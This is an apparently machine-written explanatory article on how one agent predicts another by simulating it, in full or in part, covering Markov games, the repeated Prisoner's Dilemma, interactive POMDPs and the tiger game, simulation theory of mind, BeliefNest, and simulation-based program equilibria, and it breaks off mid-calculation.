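# Simulating part of another agent: predicting its choices and its learning from its preferences and transition model

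## What it means to simulate another agent, in full or in part

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company, a chess program or a robot. When two agents act in the same environment, the best choice for one usually depends on what the other will do. One way to predict what the other will do is to simulate it, which means running a process that stands in for its decision-making and reading off the resulting choice. The agent that runs the simulation is the modelling agent, and the one it simulates is the other agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, uses the same terms.

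A full simulation of another agent runs everything in that agent, including any beliefs it has about the agent simulating it. A partial simulation keeps the other agent's preferences, its model of how the world changes, and sometimes its way of learning, and replaces the rest with simple assumptions. Partial simulation has no settled name or single inventor. Researchers in interactive decision processes, multi-agent reinforcement learning and active inference (a framework from theoretical neuroscience) each developed parts of it, and philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s that people understand one another in roughly this way.

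### A game for two agents

The usual setting is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Write *i* for the modelling agent and *j* for the other agent. In the definition that Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, gives, cut down here to two players, the game has a finite set of states $S$ and a set of actions for each agent, $A_i$ and $A_j$. In state $s$ the agents choose actions $a_i$ and $a_j$. Each then receives a reward, $r_i(s, a_i, a_j)$ or $r_j(s, a_i, a_j)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, and each agent tries to make its discounted total as large as possible. A starting distribution over states completes the definition. A policy, $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$, gives the probability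 of each action in each state. (Policies can also depend on the whole history of play.)

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a small example. In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, yet both players get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repetition changes the problem because a partner can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

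This can be written as a Markov game whose state is the pair of moves from the previous round (CC, CD, DC or DD, with the modelling agent's move first), or a blank state in the opening round. The transition rule is trivial because the next state is the pair of moves just played, so the only uncertainty is about the partner.

Suppose the modelling agent somehow knew the other agent's policy. Farina shows that the game then collapses into a Markov decision process, the standard one-agent planning problem, with transitions

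$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)$$

and with rewards averaged over $a_j$ in the same way. The partner has become part of how the world responds. The catch is the one that Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out: an agent that reasons like this can only treat others as fixed in their behaviour. A modelling agent needs some account of where $\pi_j$ comes from if it is to say what $\pi_j$ will become when something changes.

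### Six parts of an agent

For this purpose it helps to take the other agent apart.

- **Preferences**: the reward function by which it ranks outcomes, together with the weight it gives to later rewards.
- **Transition model**: its own beliefs about how the state changes after each of its actions, including how others will respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this comes down to what it expects the modelling agent to play after CC, after CD and so on.
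- **Beliefs about the current state**: trivial when both players have seen the last round, far from trivial in poker.
- **Planner**: the procedure that turns the items above into a choice of action.
- **Learning rule**: the procedure by which experience changes its transition model or its policy.
- **Model of other agents**: an explicit picture of the modelling agent as something with preferences, beliefs and a planner of its own.

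Partial simulation depends on the overlap between the transition model and the model of other agents. The transition model of the other agent, *j*, is the collapsed formula with the roles swapped, so it averages over what *j* expects the modelling agent, *i*, to do. It might include the fact that *i* defects nine times in ten after being betrayed. A partial simulation keeps that figure but omits the reasons from which an explicit model of *i* would derive it.

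*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) describes players built from separate components: a vector of preferences over the four states, a matrix of transition beliefs, a belief about the present state, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for updating the matrix. The players have no explicit model of their opponent, and everything a player knows about its opponent is contained in the transition matrix.

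Here is what each kind of simulation contains, alongside a predictor that only imitates past behaviour.

| Part of the other agent | Full copy | Partial simulation | Behavioural imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | yes | yes | no |
| Transition model | yes | yes | no |
| Beliefs about the current state | yes | simple assumption, such as "it sees what I see" | no |
| Planner | yes | simple stand-in, such as softmax choice | no |
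| Learning rule | yes | sometimes | no |
| Model of other agents | yes, including its model of the modelling agent | no, only the response probabilities in the transition model | no |

Methods for predicting another agent range from copying it in full to imitating its past behavior. At the full-copy end, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) lets an agent's beliefs about other agents nest to any depth. At the imitation end, the oldest example in Albrecht and Stone's survey is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player takes the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. More elaborate imitators condition those frequencies on the situation, but they still predict from history without modeling the other agent's goals.

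### What each can answer when circumstances change

While nothing changes, an imitator may predict as well as any other method. Suppose the other agent has cooperated after each of twenty rounds of mutual cooperation. An imitator predicts cooperation from those frequencies, and a partial simulation with reasonable inputs also predicts it. Say the inputs are the payoffs above, a discount factor of 0.9, and a transition model in which the modelling agent copies the other's previous move. The simulated agent cooperates because cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to it, while defecting forever is worth 14 (5 now and 1 in every later round) and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 26.

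Now both players learn that the game will probably stop soon, which is equivalent to lowering the discount factor to, say, 0.2. The imitator has observed only twenty cooperations, so it keeps predicting cooperation until it observes defections. The partial simulation needs only the new discount factor. Cooperating forever is now worth 3.75, alternating about 5.21 and defecting forever 5.25, so it predicts defection before anyone has defected.

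The partial simulation can, however, miss the effect of a change in the modelling agent's own payoffs. Suppose it becomes public that defecting alone now brings the modelling agent 2 instead of 5. The other agent's preferences haven't changed, and the stored copy of its transition model still holds the old response probabilities, so the partial simulation returns the old prediction. A full copy would run the other agent's reasoning about the modelling agent, find that the modelling agent is no longer tempted to defect, and perhaps predict more trust. A partial simulation that includes the learning rule can reach the same prediction, but only as the other agent gathers experience.

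*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) draws a closely related distinction for human psychology. In its example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he saw in the north lot this morning, but the truck has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace has two ways to predict that he will walk north. She can infer his belief from what he saw, and then his plan from his belief and desire. Or she may have noticed that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck. Both methods give the right answer here, but if Harold arrives to find a gorilla, only the first can still help her predict what he will do, because no record of past lunches covers that situation.

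They also differ when Grace wants to change what Harold does. Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so the door predicts his destination very well. But urging him through the south door would achieve nothing, because his belief would be the same and he would turn north once outside. Grace does better to have him look out of the south window, which could change his belief. A modelling agent in a game is usually in Grace's position. It wants to know what the other agent *would* do after each of several moves, some of which nobody has tried, and a correlation in past play can mislead it as the door would mislead Grace.

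Imitation can still be useful. Ho and colleagues themselves suppose that people rely on statistical prediction and habit for much of everyday life and turn to a causal model of the mind when the situation is new. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that a causal model could cope with rare situations where pattern recognition fails, but leaves open how it could do so if it too was built from observation. The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests part of an answer, which is that preferences inferred from common situations carry over to rare ones, provided that the planner assumption does too.

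### Two senses of learning

"How the other agent learns" can mean two things, and a simulation has to treat them differently.

An agent may revise its beliefs about how the world and its partner respond without changing its preferences or planner. The players in Demekas and colleagues' model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma learn this way. Each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating alone, 4 for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection. A player begins with no idea how its partner will respond, so it gives even odds to each move. Defecting is then worth 3 on average and cooperating 2, so it defects, as does its identical partner. Repeated mutual defection lowers the player's estimate of the chance that defecting will bring a payoff of 4, until cooperation looks better. Both players then switch back and forth between the two moves for a while before settling into permanent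 cooperation. Demekas and colleagues derived approximate formulas for when the switching starts and when it ends. Both times are inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the second is about one and a half times the first.

Because these two players are identical and choose deterministically, they always make the same move, so each comes to believe that its own defection leads to mutual defection and its own cooperation to mutual cooperation. This belief is false as a claim about cause and effect, since neither player sees the other's move before choosing, but it is why they cooperate. A modelling agent that simulated one of them using the true rules of the game, instead of the player's own transition model, would predict its choice incorrectly. The cooperation is also fragile, because with unequal learning rates or random choices, some pairs end up stuck in mutual defection.

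The other sense of learning is a change in the policy itself. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* define learning in a repeated game as modifying the policy based on the history so far. This definition doesn't require the agent to hold beliefs about its partner. The agent can raise the probability of actions that have worked well. Ho and colleagues describe habit this way, as taking the action that has worked best in the past without predicting what will follow from it.

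An agent that learns by revising its transition model can behave like one that learns by adjusting its policy directly for a long time, but the two behave differently when the payoffs change. The first can respond at once by replanning, while the second keeps taking the old action until new rewards change its policy. To simulate the first agent's next learning step, the modelling agent needs that agent's current transition model and the rule for updating it. For the second, it needs the current policy and the rule for adjusting it.

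### The simulation theory of mind

The idea that one mind might predict another by running part of itself is older than these methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) dates the modern theory to two 1986 papers, by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, and illustrates it with a chess player who predicts an opponent's next move by imagining what she would do in the opponent's place.

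Stich and Nichols (1992), who were critics of simulation theory, explained in *Folk Psychology* how it would have to work. A person's beliefs and desires normally feed into a decision-making system, which passes its decisions to the systems that control action. To predict someone else, the person disconnects the decision-making system from action control, so that it runs "off-line", and gives it pretend beliefs and desires that match the other's. The system decides as usual, and the person takes its decision as a prediction of what the other will do. Stich and Nichols describe this as using "(part of) your own cognitive mechanism as a model for (part of) his". In agent terms, the person runs their own planner on the other's preferences and beliefs.

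The rival view, theory-theory, is that people predict each other from a body of mostly unconscious knowledge about minds. Stich and Nichols compare the two views to two ways an engineer can predict how a new aeroplane will fly. She can calculate from a textbook of aerodynamics, as in theory-theory, or watch a model in a wind tunnel, as in simulation.

*Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes off-line simulation, which needs no stored information about how minds work, from the kind a computer does when it forecasts a forest fire from equations. Most artificial agents that simulate others do some of each. For example, a program that runs its own planner on estimates of another agent's preferences is reusing a mechanism, but the estimates are information about that agent. If the program also predicts the agent's choices with a softmax rule that it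 doesn't use for its own choices, that rule is information about the agent too.

Using one's own planner to simulate another agent works best when the two agents are similar. Polceanu and Buche (2014), in *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework*, reviewed artificial agents that do this and found that they did well among agents like themselves, but that the more another agent differed from them, the harder it was to map its characteristics onto their own. Cuzzolin therefore treats simulation of the self as a starting point for when there is no evidence about the other agent yet.

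Nichols and colleagues also ran an experiment against the theory as an account of people. Off-line simulation, they argued, can go wrong in only two ways: the predictor's decision-making system differs from the target's, or the pretend inputs are wrong. They gave 15 people a lottery ticket and let another 15 choose one of three, then asked each for a price at which they would sell it back. Those who had chosen asked for $6.29 on average, the others for $1.60. Separate groups of observers then watched a videotape of someone going through one procedure or the other and predicted that person's price. Their average predictions were $7.82 with a choice and $9.37 without, a difference that was not statistically significant and pointed the wrong way. (With predictions above $15 discarded it pointed the right way, $4.62 against $3.47, and was still not significant.)

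The observers came from the same population as the ticket-holders, so their decision-making systems should have matched, and they had seen everything relevant happen. Theory-theorists can easily explain the observers' mistake by saying that common knowledge about minds does not include this quirk. A defender of simulation could still reply that watching a stranger pick a ticket does not affect a person the way picking one does. Even if that is right, the observers went wrong because they left out something that choosing changes, and a partial simulation given only the obvious preferences and beliefs would make the same mistake.

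## Full nested simulation: how it works, what it gives and what it costs

A full nested simulation is meant to copy everything about the other agent. Its best-known formal version is the interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planning problem of a single agent that can't see the state directly. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, and updates it after every action and observation.

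The running example is the tiger game. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening for a growl gives −1. An agent that listens hears the growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the two-agent version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. Each agent also hears creaks that indicate with 90% accuracy whether the other has just opened a door. Each agent's actions affect the other's payoff only indirectly, because opening a door makes every earlier growl uninformative.

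### The other agent as part of the state

An ordinary POMDP can include a second player only as noise, such as a fixed 10% chance each round that a given door opens by itself. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent, *j*, to the state, so the modelling agent, *i*, holds beliefs over pairs $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m_j$ is the model of *j*. Agent *i* can therefore believe that the tiger is probably on the left and that *j* probably thinks it is on the right.

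Some of these models are simple. For example, *j* might pick actions at random, or follow fictitious play or a small finite-state machine. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call such models "subintentional" because they contain no goals or beliefs. An "intentional" model contains *j*'s preferences, its available actions, its transition model, an account of what it can observe, its planning horizon or discount factor, and its current belief. To predict *j*'s action from an intentional model, *i* solves *j*'s decision problem and assumes that *j* takes the best action, choosing with equal probability among tied actions. *j*'s belief, like *i*'s, is a distribution over physical states and models of the other agent.

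The framework also assumes that agents can't inspect or rewrite each other's models. Agent *i* can change what *j* believes only by changing something that *j* observes, and it can learn about *j* only from the effects of *j*'s actions.

### One step of the belief update

After *i* takes action $a_i$ and observes $o_i$, its new belief is

$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, m_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, \tau(m_j, a_j, o_j, m_j')$$

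Here $O_i$ and $O_j$ give the probability of each agent's observations. The last factor, $\tau$, equals 1 if an agent described by $m_j$ would be described by $m_j'$ after taking action $a_j$ and observing $o_j$, and 0 otherwise.

The formula requires more work than its single-agent counterpart in two places. To predict how the physical state changes, *i* needs $\Pr(a_j \mid m_j)$, so it has to solve *j*'s decision problem for every model of *j* it considers plausible. *i* also can't see what *j* observed, so it has to carry out *j*'s belief update for each possible observation. If *j*'s model contains a model of *i*, that update requires another one nested inside it.

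Suppose *i* has no idea where the tiger is and knows that *j* has no idea either. Agent *i* listens. Opening a door at even odds would earn *j* −45 on average, compared with −1 for listening, so *i* predicts that *j* listens too. Agent *j* will then hear a growl from the left or the right, which leaves four possible interactive states.

| Tiger | *j* hears a growl from | *j*'s new probability for "left" | *i*'s belief before its own observation | *i*'s belief after a left growl and no creak |
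|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | right | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | left | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The last column is each earlier figure multiplied by the probability of what *i* heard (0.85 × 0.9 if the tiger is on the left, 0.15 × 0.9 if it is on the right), then rescaled. Agent *i* now assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, the same as a lone listener would. It also assigns probability 0.745 to *j* leaning left, which a lone listener's belief does not include.

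How much that extra knowledge helps depends on the planning horizon. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared an agent that models *j* at one level with one that treats *j* as fixed noise. With one round to play, the two do equally well. With two rounds, the modelling agent does better because it knows that *j* will behave differently in the last round than in the one before. From three rounds on, it also gains from tracking *j*'s beliefs. For example, if *i* starts with no information about what *j* believes, then listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak, it assigns a probability of 0.966 to *j* listening next. Under the noise model, that probability would still be 0.8. A creak suggests that *j* has just opened a door and won't open another for the next two rounds, so two new growls from the same side are enough evidence for *i* to act. These results come from a game with two physical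 states, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi say that anything beyond toy problems needs approximation.

### Where the nesting stops

Beliefs about another agent's beliefs can nest infinitely, and no program can compute an infinite nesting exactly. The usable version therefore builds the nesting from level 0 up to a chosen depth $l$. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on.

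The lowest level rests on an assumption about the other agent's behaviour, and that assumption affects every level above it. If level 0 treats the other agent as opening doors at random, a level-1 agent predicts someone who plans around random door-opening, and a level-2 agent plans around that prediction.

Because its depth is finite, even this "full" simulation can't correctly model an agent that reasons at the same level. A level-3 agent *i* has models of *j* only up to level 2, so if *j* also reasons at level 3, none of *i*'s models describes it correctly. Adding a level to *i* doesn't help if *j* adds one as well. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi connect this limit to a known impossibility result about self-reference, similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. To be optimal without limits, an agent would have to model the other agent's modelling of itself.

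### Counting the decision problems

Let $M$ be the number of candidate models an agent considers at each level. A level-3 agent with $M = 10$ wants to know what *j* will do, so it has ten level-2 models of *j* to solve. Solving any one of them means predicting what *i* will do from *j*'s point of view, which takes ten level-1 models of *i*, or 100 in all. Each of those needs ten level-0 models of *j*, which adds 1,000. The total is

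$$M + M^2 + M^3 = 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110$$

decision problems, before *i* has solved its own. The last term dominates, so the count for depth $l$ grows as $M^l$, the figure that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give. A fourth level would raise the total to 11,110. Considering twenty candidates at depth 3 would raise it to 8,420, and so would adding a third agent, because each agent would then have two others to model with ten candidates apiece.

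This count applies when each candidate has its own ten candidates for the level below. If all the candidates on a level shared one list, an agent that stored its solutions would need only 30 solutions. But sharing is hard to maintain during play, because each candidate makes its own hypothetical observations and forms its own beliefs.

Each of the 1,110 problems is a POMDP, and even one POMDP is hard to solve. Solving POMDPs with a finite planning horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

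### Large belief spaces and long histories

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) distinguishes two sources of computational difficulty besides the number of models. These are the size of the space of beliefs (the "curse of dimensionality") and the number of possible futures (the "curse of history").

Beliefs quickly get more complicated with each level of nesting. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger, showing how likely each value of the other agent's level-0 belief is. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such pairs. Because a curve can have any shape, no fixed list of numbers can describe this distribution in general. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that a level-2 belief can't assign a probability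 to every possible lower-level belief, so any program has to restrict the shapes it allows.

Their own remedy is sampling. An ordinary particle filter represents a belief by a set of sample states, or particles. It moves each particle forward, weights it by how well it fits the latest observation, and resamples in proportion to the weights. In the interactive version, each particle holds a physical state and a model of *j*, and if that model is itself nested, then *j*'s belief is another set of particles. To move one particle forward, the program does the following:

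1. It solves *j*'s decision problem and draws an action for *j*.
2. It draws the next physical state.
3. For each thing *j* might observe, it updates *j*'s belief, by running the whole filter again one level down if necessary.
4. It weights the result by the probability of *j*'s observation and of *i*'s own.

In tests on the tiger game and a machine-maintenance problem, the approximation got closer to the exact answer with more particles, but level-2 beliefs needed considerably more particles than level-1 beliefs for similar accuracy. Sampling makes each belief manageable, but the number of particles still grows exponentially with the nesting level. With 100 particles in every set, a level-1 belief takes 100 and a level-2 belief takes 10,000.

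The curse of history would be there even without nesting. An agent in the two-player tiger game has three actions and six possible observations, so one step of planning leads to as many as 18 new beliefs, two steps to 324 and three to 5,832. A longer planning horizon makes this worse, whereas a greater nesting depth makes the agent repeat it for more models. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce the branching by following only a sample of the likely observations, and apply the same trick to the models at every level. It helps considerably, but they don't claim that it removes the problem. (Nested MDPs, in which every agent sees the physical state, avoid the belief spaces but keep the levels.)

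Other researchers have tried to avoid building the full nested simulation. In the 1990s, Lee and Wilks's *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* described ViewGen, a dialogue program that can simulate John simulating Mary making a plan, to any depth, but creates each inner belief only when a plan needs it. The program assumes that other agents share its beliefs unless it has evidence to the contrary. An earlier study of recorded dialogues by Lee had found no exchange that needed more than two levels of nesting. That is encouraging for conversation, where people can quickly correct a misunderstanding, but it may not apply to games like poker, where opponents have no reason to correct each other.

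In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021) object that interactive POMDPs rely on sampling, which limits the size of the problems they can handle. They trained cooperating agents that keep only one level of belief about belief, stored as a single best estimate of what the partner believes instead of a distribution over its possible beliefs. The agents performed close to the best existing methods in two cooperative games. In training, however, each partner revealed its private information after the game and supplied a coarse version of its beliefs, which an opponent would be unlikely to do.

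### What BeliefNest stores at each level

*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) builds nested simulators inside the video game Minecraft. One region of the game world is the real environment. Every other region shows the world as some agent believes it to be, or as one agent believes that another believes it to be. If Alice has seen a red block that Bob hasn't, the block appears in the region for Alice's beliefs but not in the region for what Alice thinks Bob believes.

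Each region has to store the complete state of the environment and its agents, plus each agent's current belief. It also stores timelines of how events unfolded, with branches that let a user go back and try a different plan. A region runs in one of two modes. In "follow" mode, it receives a belief from the level above and rebuilds its scenery to match. In "control" mode, it stops receiving updates, and its agents act out a hypothetical future that doesn't affect the real world.

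In every mode, each update repeats the same steps for every agent in the region. The program works out what the agent can see from its position, updates the agent's beliefs about visible things, leaves the rest unchanged, and sends the new belief one level down. With three agents and three levels of belief, a complete nest would need 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 belief regions besides the real one. BeliefNest adds and removes regions as needed, so it doesn't have to build all of them.

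This growth comes from the number of agents. Each region shows one definite arrangement of the world, without probabilities, so BeliefNest has a single candidate model of each agent where an interactive POMDP might have ten. The system therefore needs far less computation, but it can't express doubt. One test was based on the Sally-Anne task from developmental psychology. Sally puts a diamond in the left-hand box and walks away, and Anne moves it to the right-hand box. When Sally was behind a wall and couldn't see the move, the observer's copy of her correctly went to the left-hand box. In another version, Sally could see the move, but the observer couldn't see where Sally had gone. The copy again went to the left-hand box, although the real Sally knew the diamond had moved. An observer with two candidate models of Sally could have expressed uncertainty.

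A second test added another level of nesting, and its result is harder to interpret. An ice cream seller tells John that the seller is moving from location A to location B, and later tells Mary too, without John knowing. Sagara and colleagues report that, in the region for what the observer thinks John thinks Mary believes, Mary went to location B, and they describe this as the expected answer. But if John doesn't know Mary was told, he should expect her to go to location A. Either the write-up swapped the two locations or the deeper simulation failed, so the Sally-Anne results are better evidence that the nesting works.

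BeliefNest also leaves out parts of the agent that an intentional model would include. The experimenters gave each simulated agent its goal, such as getting a diamond, and used the language model GPT-4o as the planner for every agent.

### When two programs run each other

The nesting in an interactive POMDP stops at level 0 because the designer sets that limit. Programs that run each other need a different way to stop. Suppose two players each submit a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code. An obvious rule is to simulate the other program and do whatever it does. If both programs follow this rule, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither returns an answer.

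A random chance of stopping solves this. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from a program Oesterheld proposed in 2019, which cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations has an average length of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that result, so both players cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 3. A player who submitted a program that always defects against this one would get 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.2.

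The method only requires running the other program, so it works on a large neural network whose code nobody can interpret. It is also less brittle than the rule of cooperating only with exact copies of oneself, because a program following that rule would defect against a copy with a trivial change in wording.

With three players, though, the simple version fails. Each program must simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2$\epsilon$ new ones on average. For $\epsilon$ = 0.05 that is 1.9, and the expected number of simulations ten levels deep is about 613. If each program either stops at once with probability 0.05 or simulates both others, the process has a 1 in 19 chance of finishing.

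Simulating one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always work either. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 has to punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defects. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell which of them to punish, because player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may have been punishing player 3 for defecting.

Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\epsilon$ and calls that count $T$. If $T$ is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, in which the count is smaller. The nesting can therefore never go deeper than $T$, which guarantees that the programs stop. Each shortened list looks like an ordinary random list, so a simulated program can't detect that it is in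 a simulation. The programs can still take a long time to stop. With three players and $T$ = 5, programs that don't store earlier results would make 4⁵ = 1,024 runs for each player.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, with the shared list, these programs can support as an equilibrium any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without the list, simulation-based programs can't support all of these outcomes.

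### Recursive joint simulation

In Cooper and colleagues' setting, each program runs its own simulations. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a shared device that runs all the agents together and shows every agent the result before anyone acts.

A single simulation of this kind doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that their choice can no longer affect anyone else's, so they defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents their own simulation device, the agents inside that simulation another, and so on. Each device runs a further simulation with probability $p$ and otherwise runs nothing. When a device runs nothing, the innermost agents act without having seen a simulation. The agents one level up see those actions and then act, and so on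 up to the real agents, whose actions alone determine the payoffs.

The main theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discount factor $p$. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last. Only the last round yields a payoff, but no agent knows which round is the last. Counting from zero, round $k$ is the last one with probability $p^k(1 - p)$, which is the weight discounting gives to round $k$ in a repeated game. Strategies therefore earn the same expected payoffs in both games, and results about repeated games carry over, including the existence of cooperative equilibria.

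The reasoning also holds from the point of view of an agent that doesn't know whether it is simulated. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in one of the simulations, and this agent has seen only cooperation. It is real with probability $1 - p$, in which case defecting earns it 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect in turn, so its real counterpart gets 1 instead of 3. The possible gain and loss are both 2, so cooperating is at least as good whenever $p$ is at least one half. With a 1% chance of refusal, defecting would gain 2 with probability 0.01 and lose 2 with probability 0.99.

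But cooperation is only one of the equilibria. Mutual defection is another, and so are lopsided arrangements in which one agent threatens to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited in, say, every tenth simulation. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice because people would have to agree to use it, and would do so only if they expected to gain. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also fails if the number of simulations is fixed in advance. If the device can run at most three, an agent that has watched three knows it is real and defects. An agent that has watched two anticipates this and defects too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the start.

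The result also depends on access that a modelling agent usually lacks. The device must be able to run each agent's actual decision procedure, everyone must trust whoever operates it, and the agents must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues give an example that meets these conditions. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does too, so each gives a third party a short program that turns a list of earlier donations into a new one. The third party runs the programs recursively and pays out what the top-level run outputs. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banking systems, which would be much harder to provide.

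Neither a partial simulation nor an interactive POMDP, which assumes that agents can't observe each other's models, has access to the other agent's actual decision procedure, so both run a reconstruction of that agent. In the joint simulation, an agent cooperates because its choice, if it turns out to be the simulated one, decides what its opponent does in reality. When the modelling agent instead runs a reconstruction built from inferred preferences, the other agent can defect in a one-off game without changing what the reconstruction does. The modelling agent may still predict the defection correctly, but its simulation gives the other agent no new reason to cooperate.

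## Predicting an agent from its preferences and its transition model

A modelling agent *i* can predict another agent *j*'s choice from a small reconstruction of *j*. If *i* has estimates of what *j* wants and of how *j* expects the world to respond to its actions, it can give both to an ordinary planning algorithm and use the result as its prediction. How *i* gets those estimates is a separate problem, so we assume for now that it has them.

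### Solving the other agent's decision problem

Write $T_j(s' \mid s, a_j)$ for *j*'s transition model, which already averages over what *j* expects *i* to do, and $R_j(s, a_j)$ for the reward *j* expects, averaged in the same way. The value to *j* of taking action $a_j$ in state $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q_j(s, a_j) = R_j(s, a_j) + \gamma_j \sum_{s'} T_j(s' \mid s, a_j) \max_{a'} Q_j(s', a')$$

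An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state on. A program can compute these values with value iteration, which sets them all to zero and then repeatedly recalculates them using this rule until they barely change.

The next step turns these values into probabilities by softmax choice, with precision $\beta$:

$$\hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_j(s, a_j)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_j(s, a')}}$$

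The simulated agent picks actions at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is very high. At intermediate values, two actions of nearly equal value get nearly equal probability. Finally, *i* treats $\hat{\pi}_j$ as part of the environment and plans its own best response. The procedure therefore solves two single-agent planning problems in sequence.

*i* uses value iteration and softmax in place of *j*'s own planner. As in any partial simulation, *i* also assumes that *j* sees the true state, and only the response probabilities inside $T_j$ represent what *j* believes about *i*. Without a learning rule, those probabilities stay fixed throughout the prediction.

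The intentional models in an interactive POMDP use a stricter rule than softmax, in which *j* always takes its best action. Under that rule a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 give the same certainty, and a tiny error in the estimates can reverse the prediction. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) describes how PsychSim, a social simulation platform, handles this. A PsychSim agent runs its own solution algorithm on its models of other agents, but those models usually leave out variables that hardly affect the modelling agent's own reward. These omissions cause errors, so PsychSim usually predicts others with a softmax, which is less sensitive to such errors. The precision parameter therefore covers both *j*'s real inconsistency and *i*'s ignorance about *j*, and it is impossible to tell from a prediction of 0.7 alone which of them is responsible.

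### Two partners with the same preferences

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose *j* discounts future payoffs by a factor of 0.9 and believes that *i* cooperates with probability 0.9 after *j* has cooperated and 0.1 after *j* has defected. This belief depends only on *j*'s last move, so *j* is always in one of two situations.

When *j* expects 0.9, cooperating brings it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 this round, and it can go on cooperating for a total of 2.7/(1 − 0.9) = 27.00. Defecting brings 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 this round but leaves *j* expecting only 0.1 in the next. From there its best move is to cooperate and win back *i*'s trust, which is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 27 = 24.60. Defecting is therefore worth 4.6 + 0.9 × 24.60 = 26.74. Cooperation leads by 0.26, and at precision 4 the simulated *j* cooperates with probability

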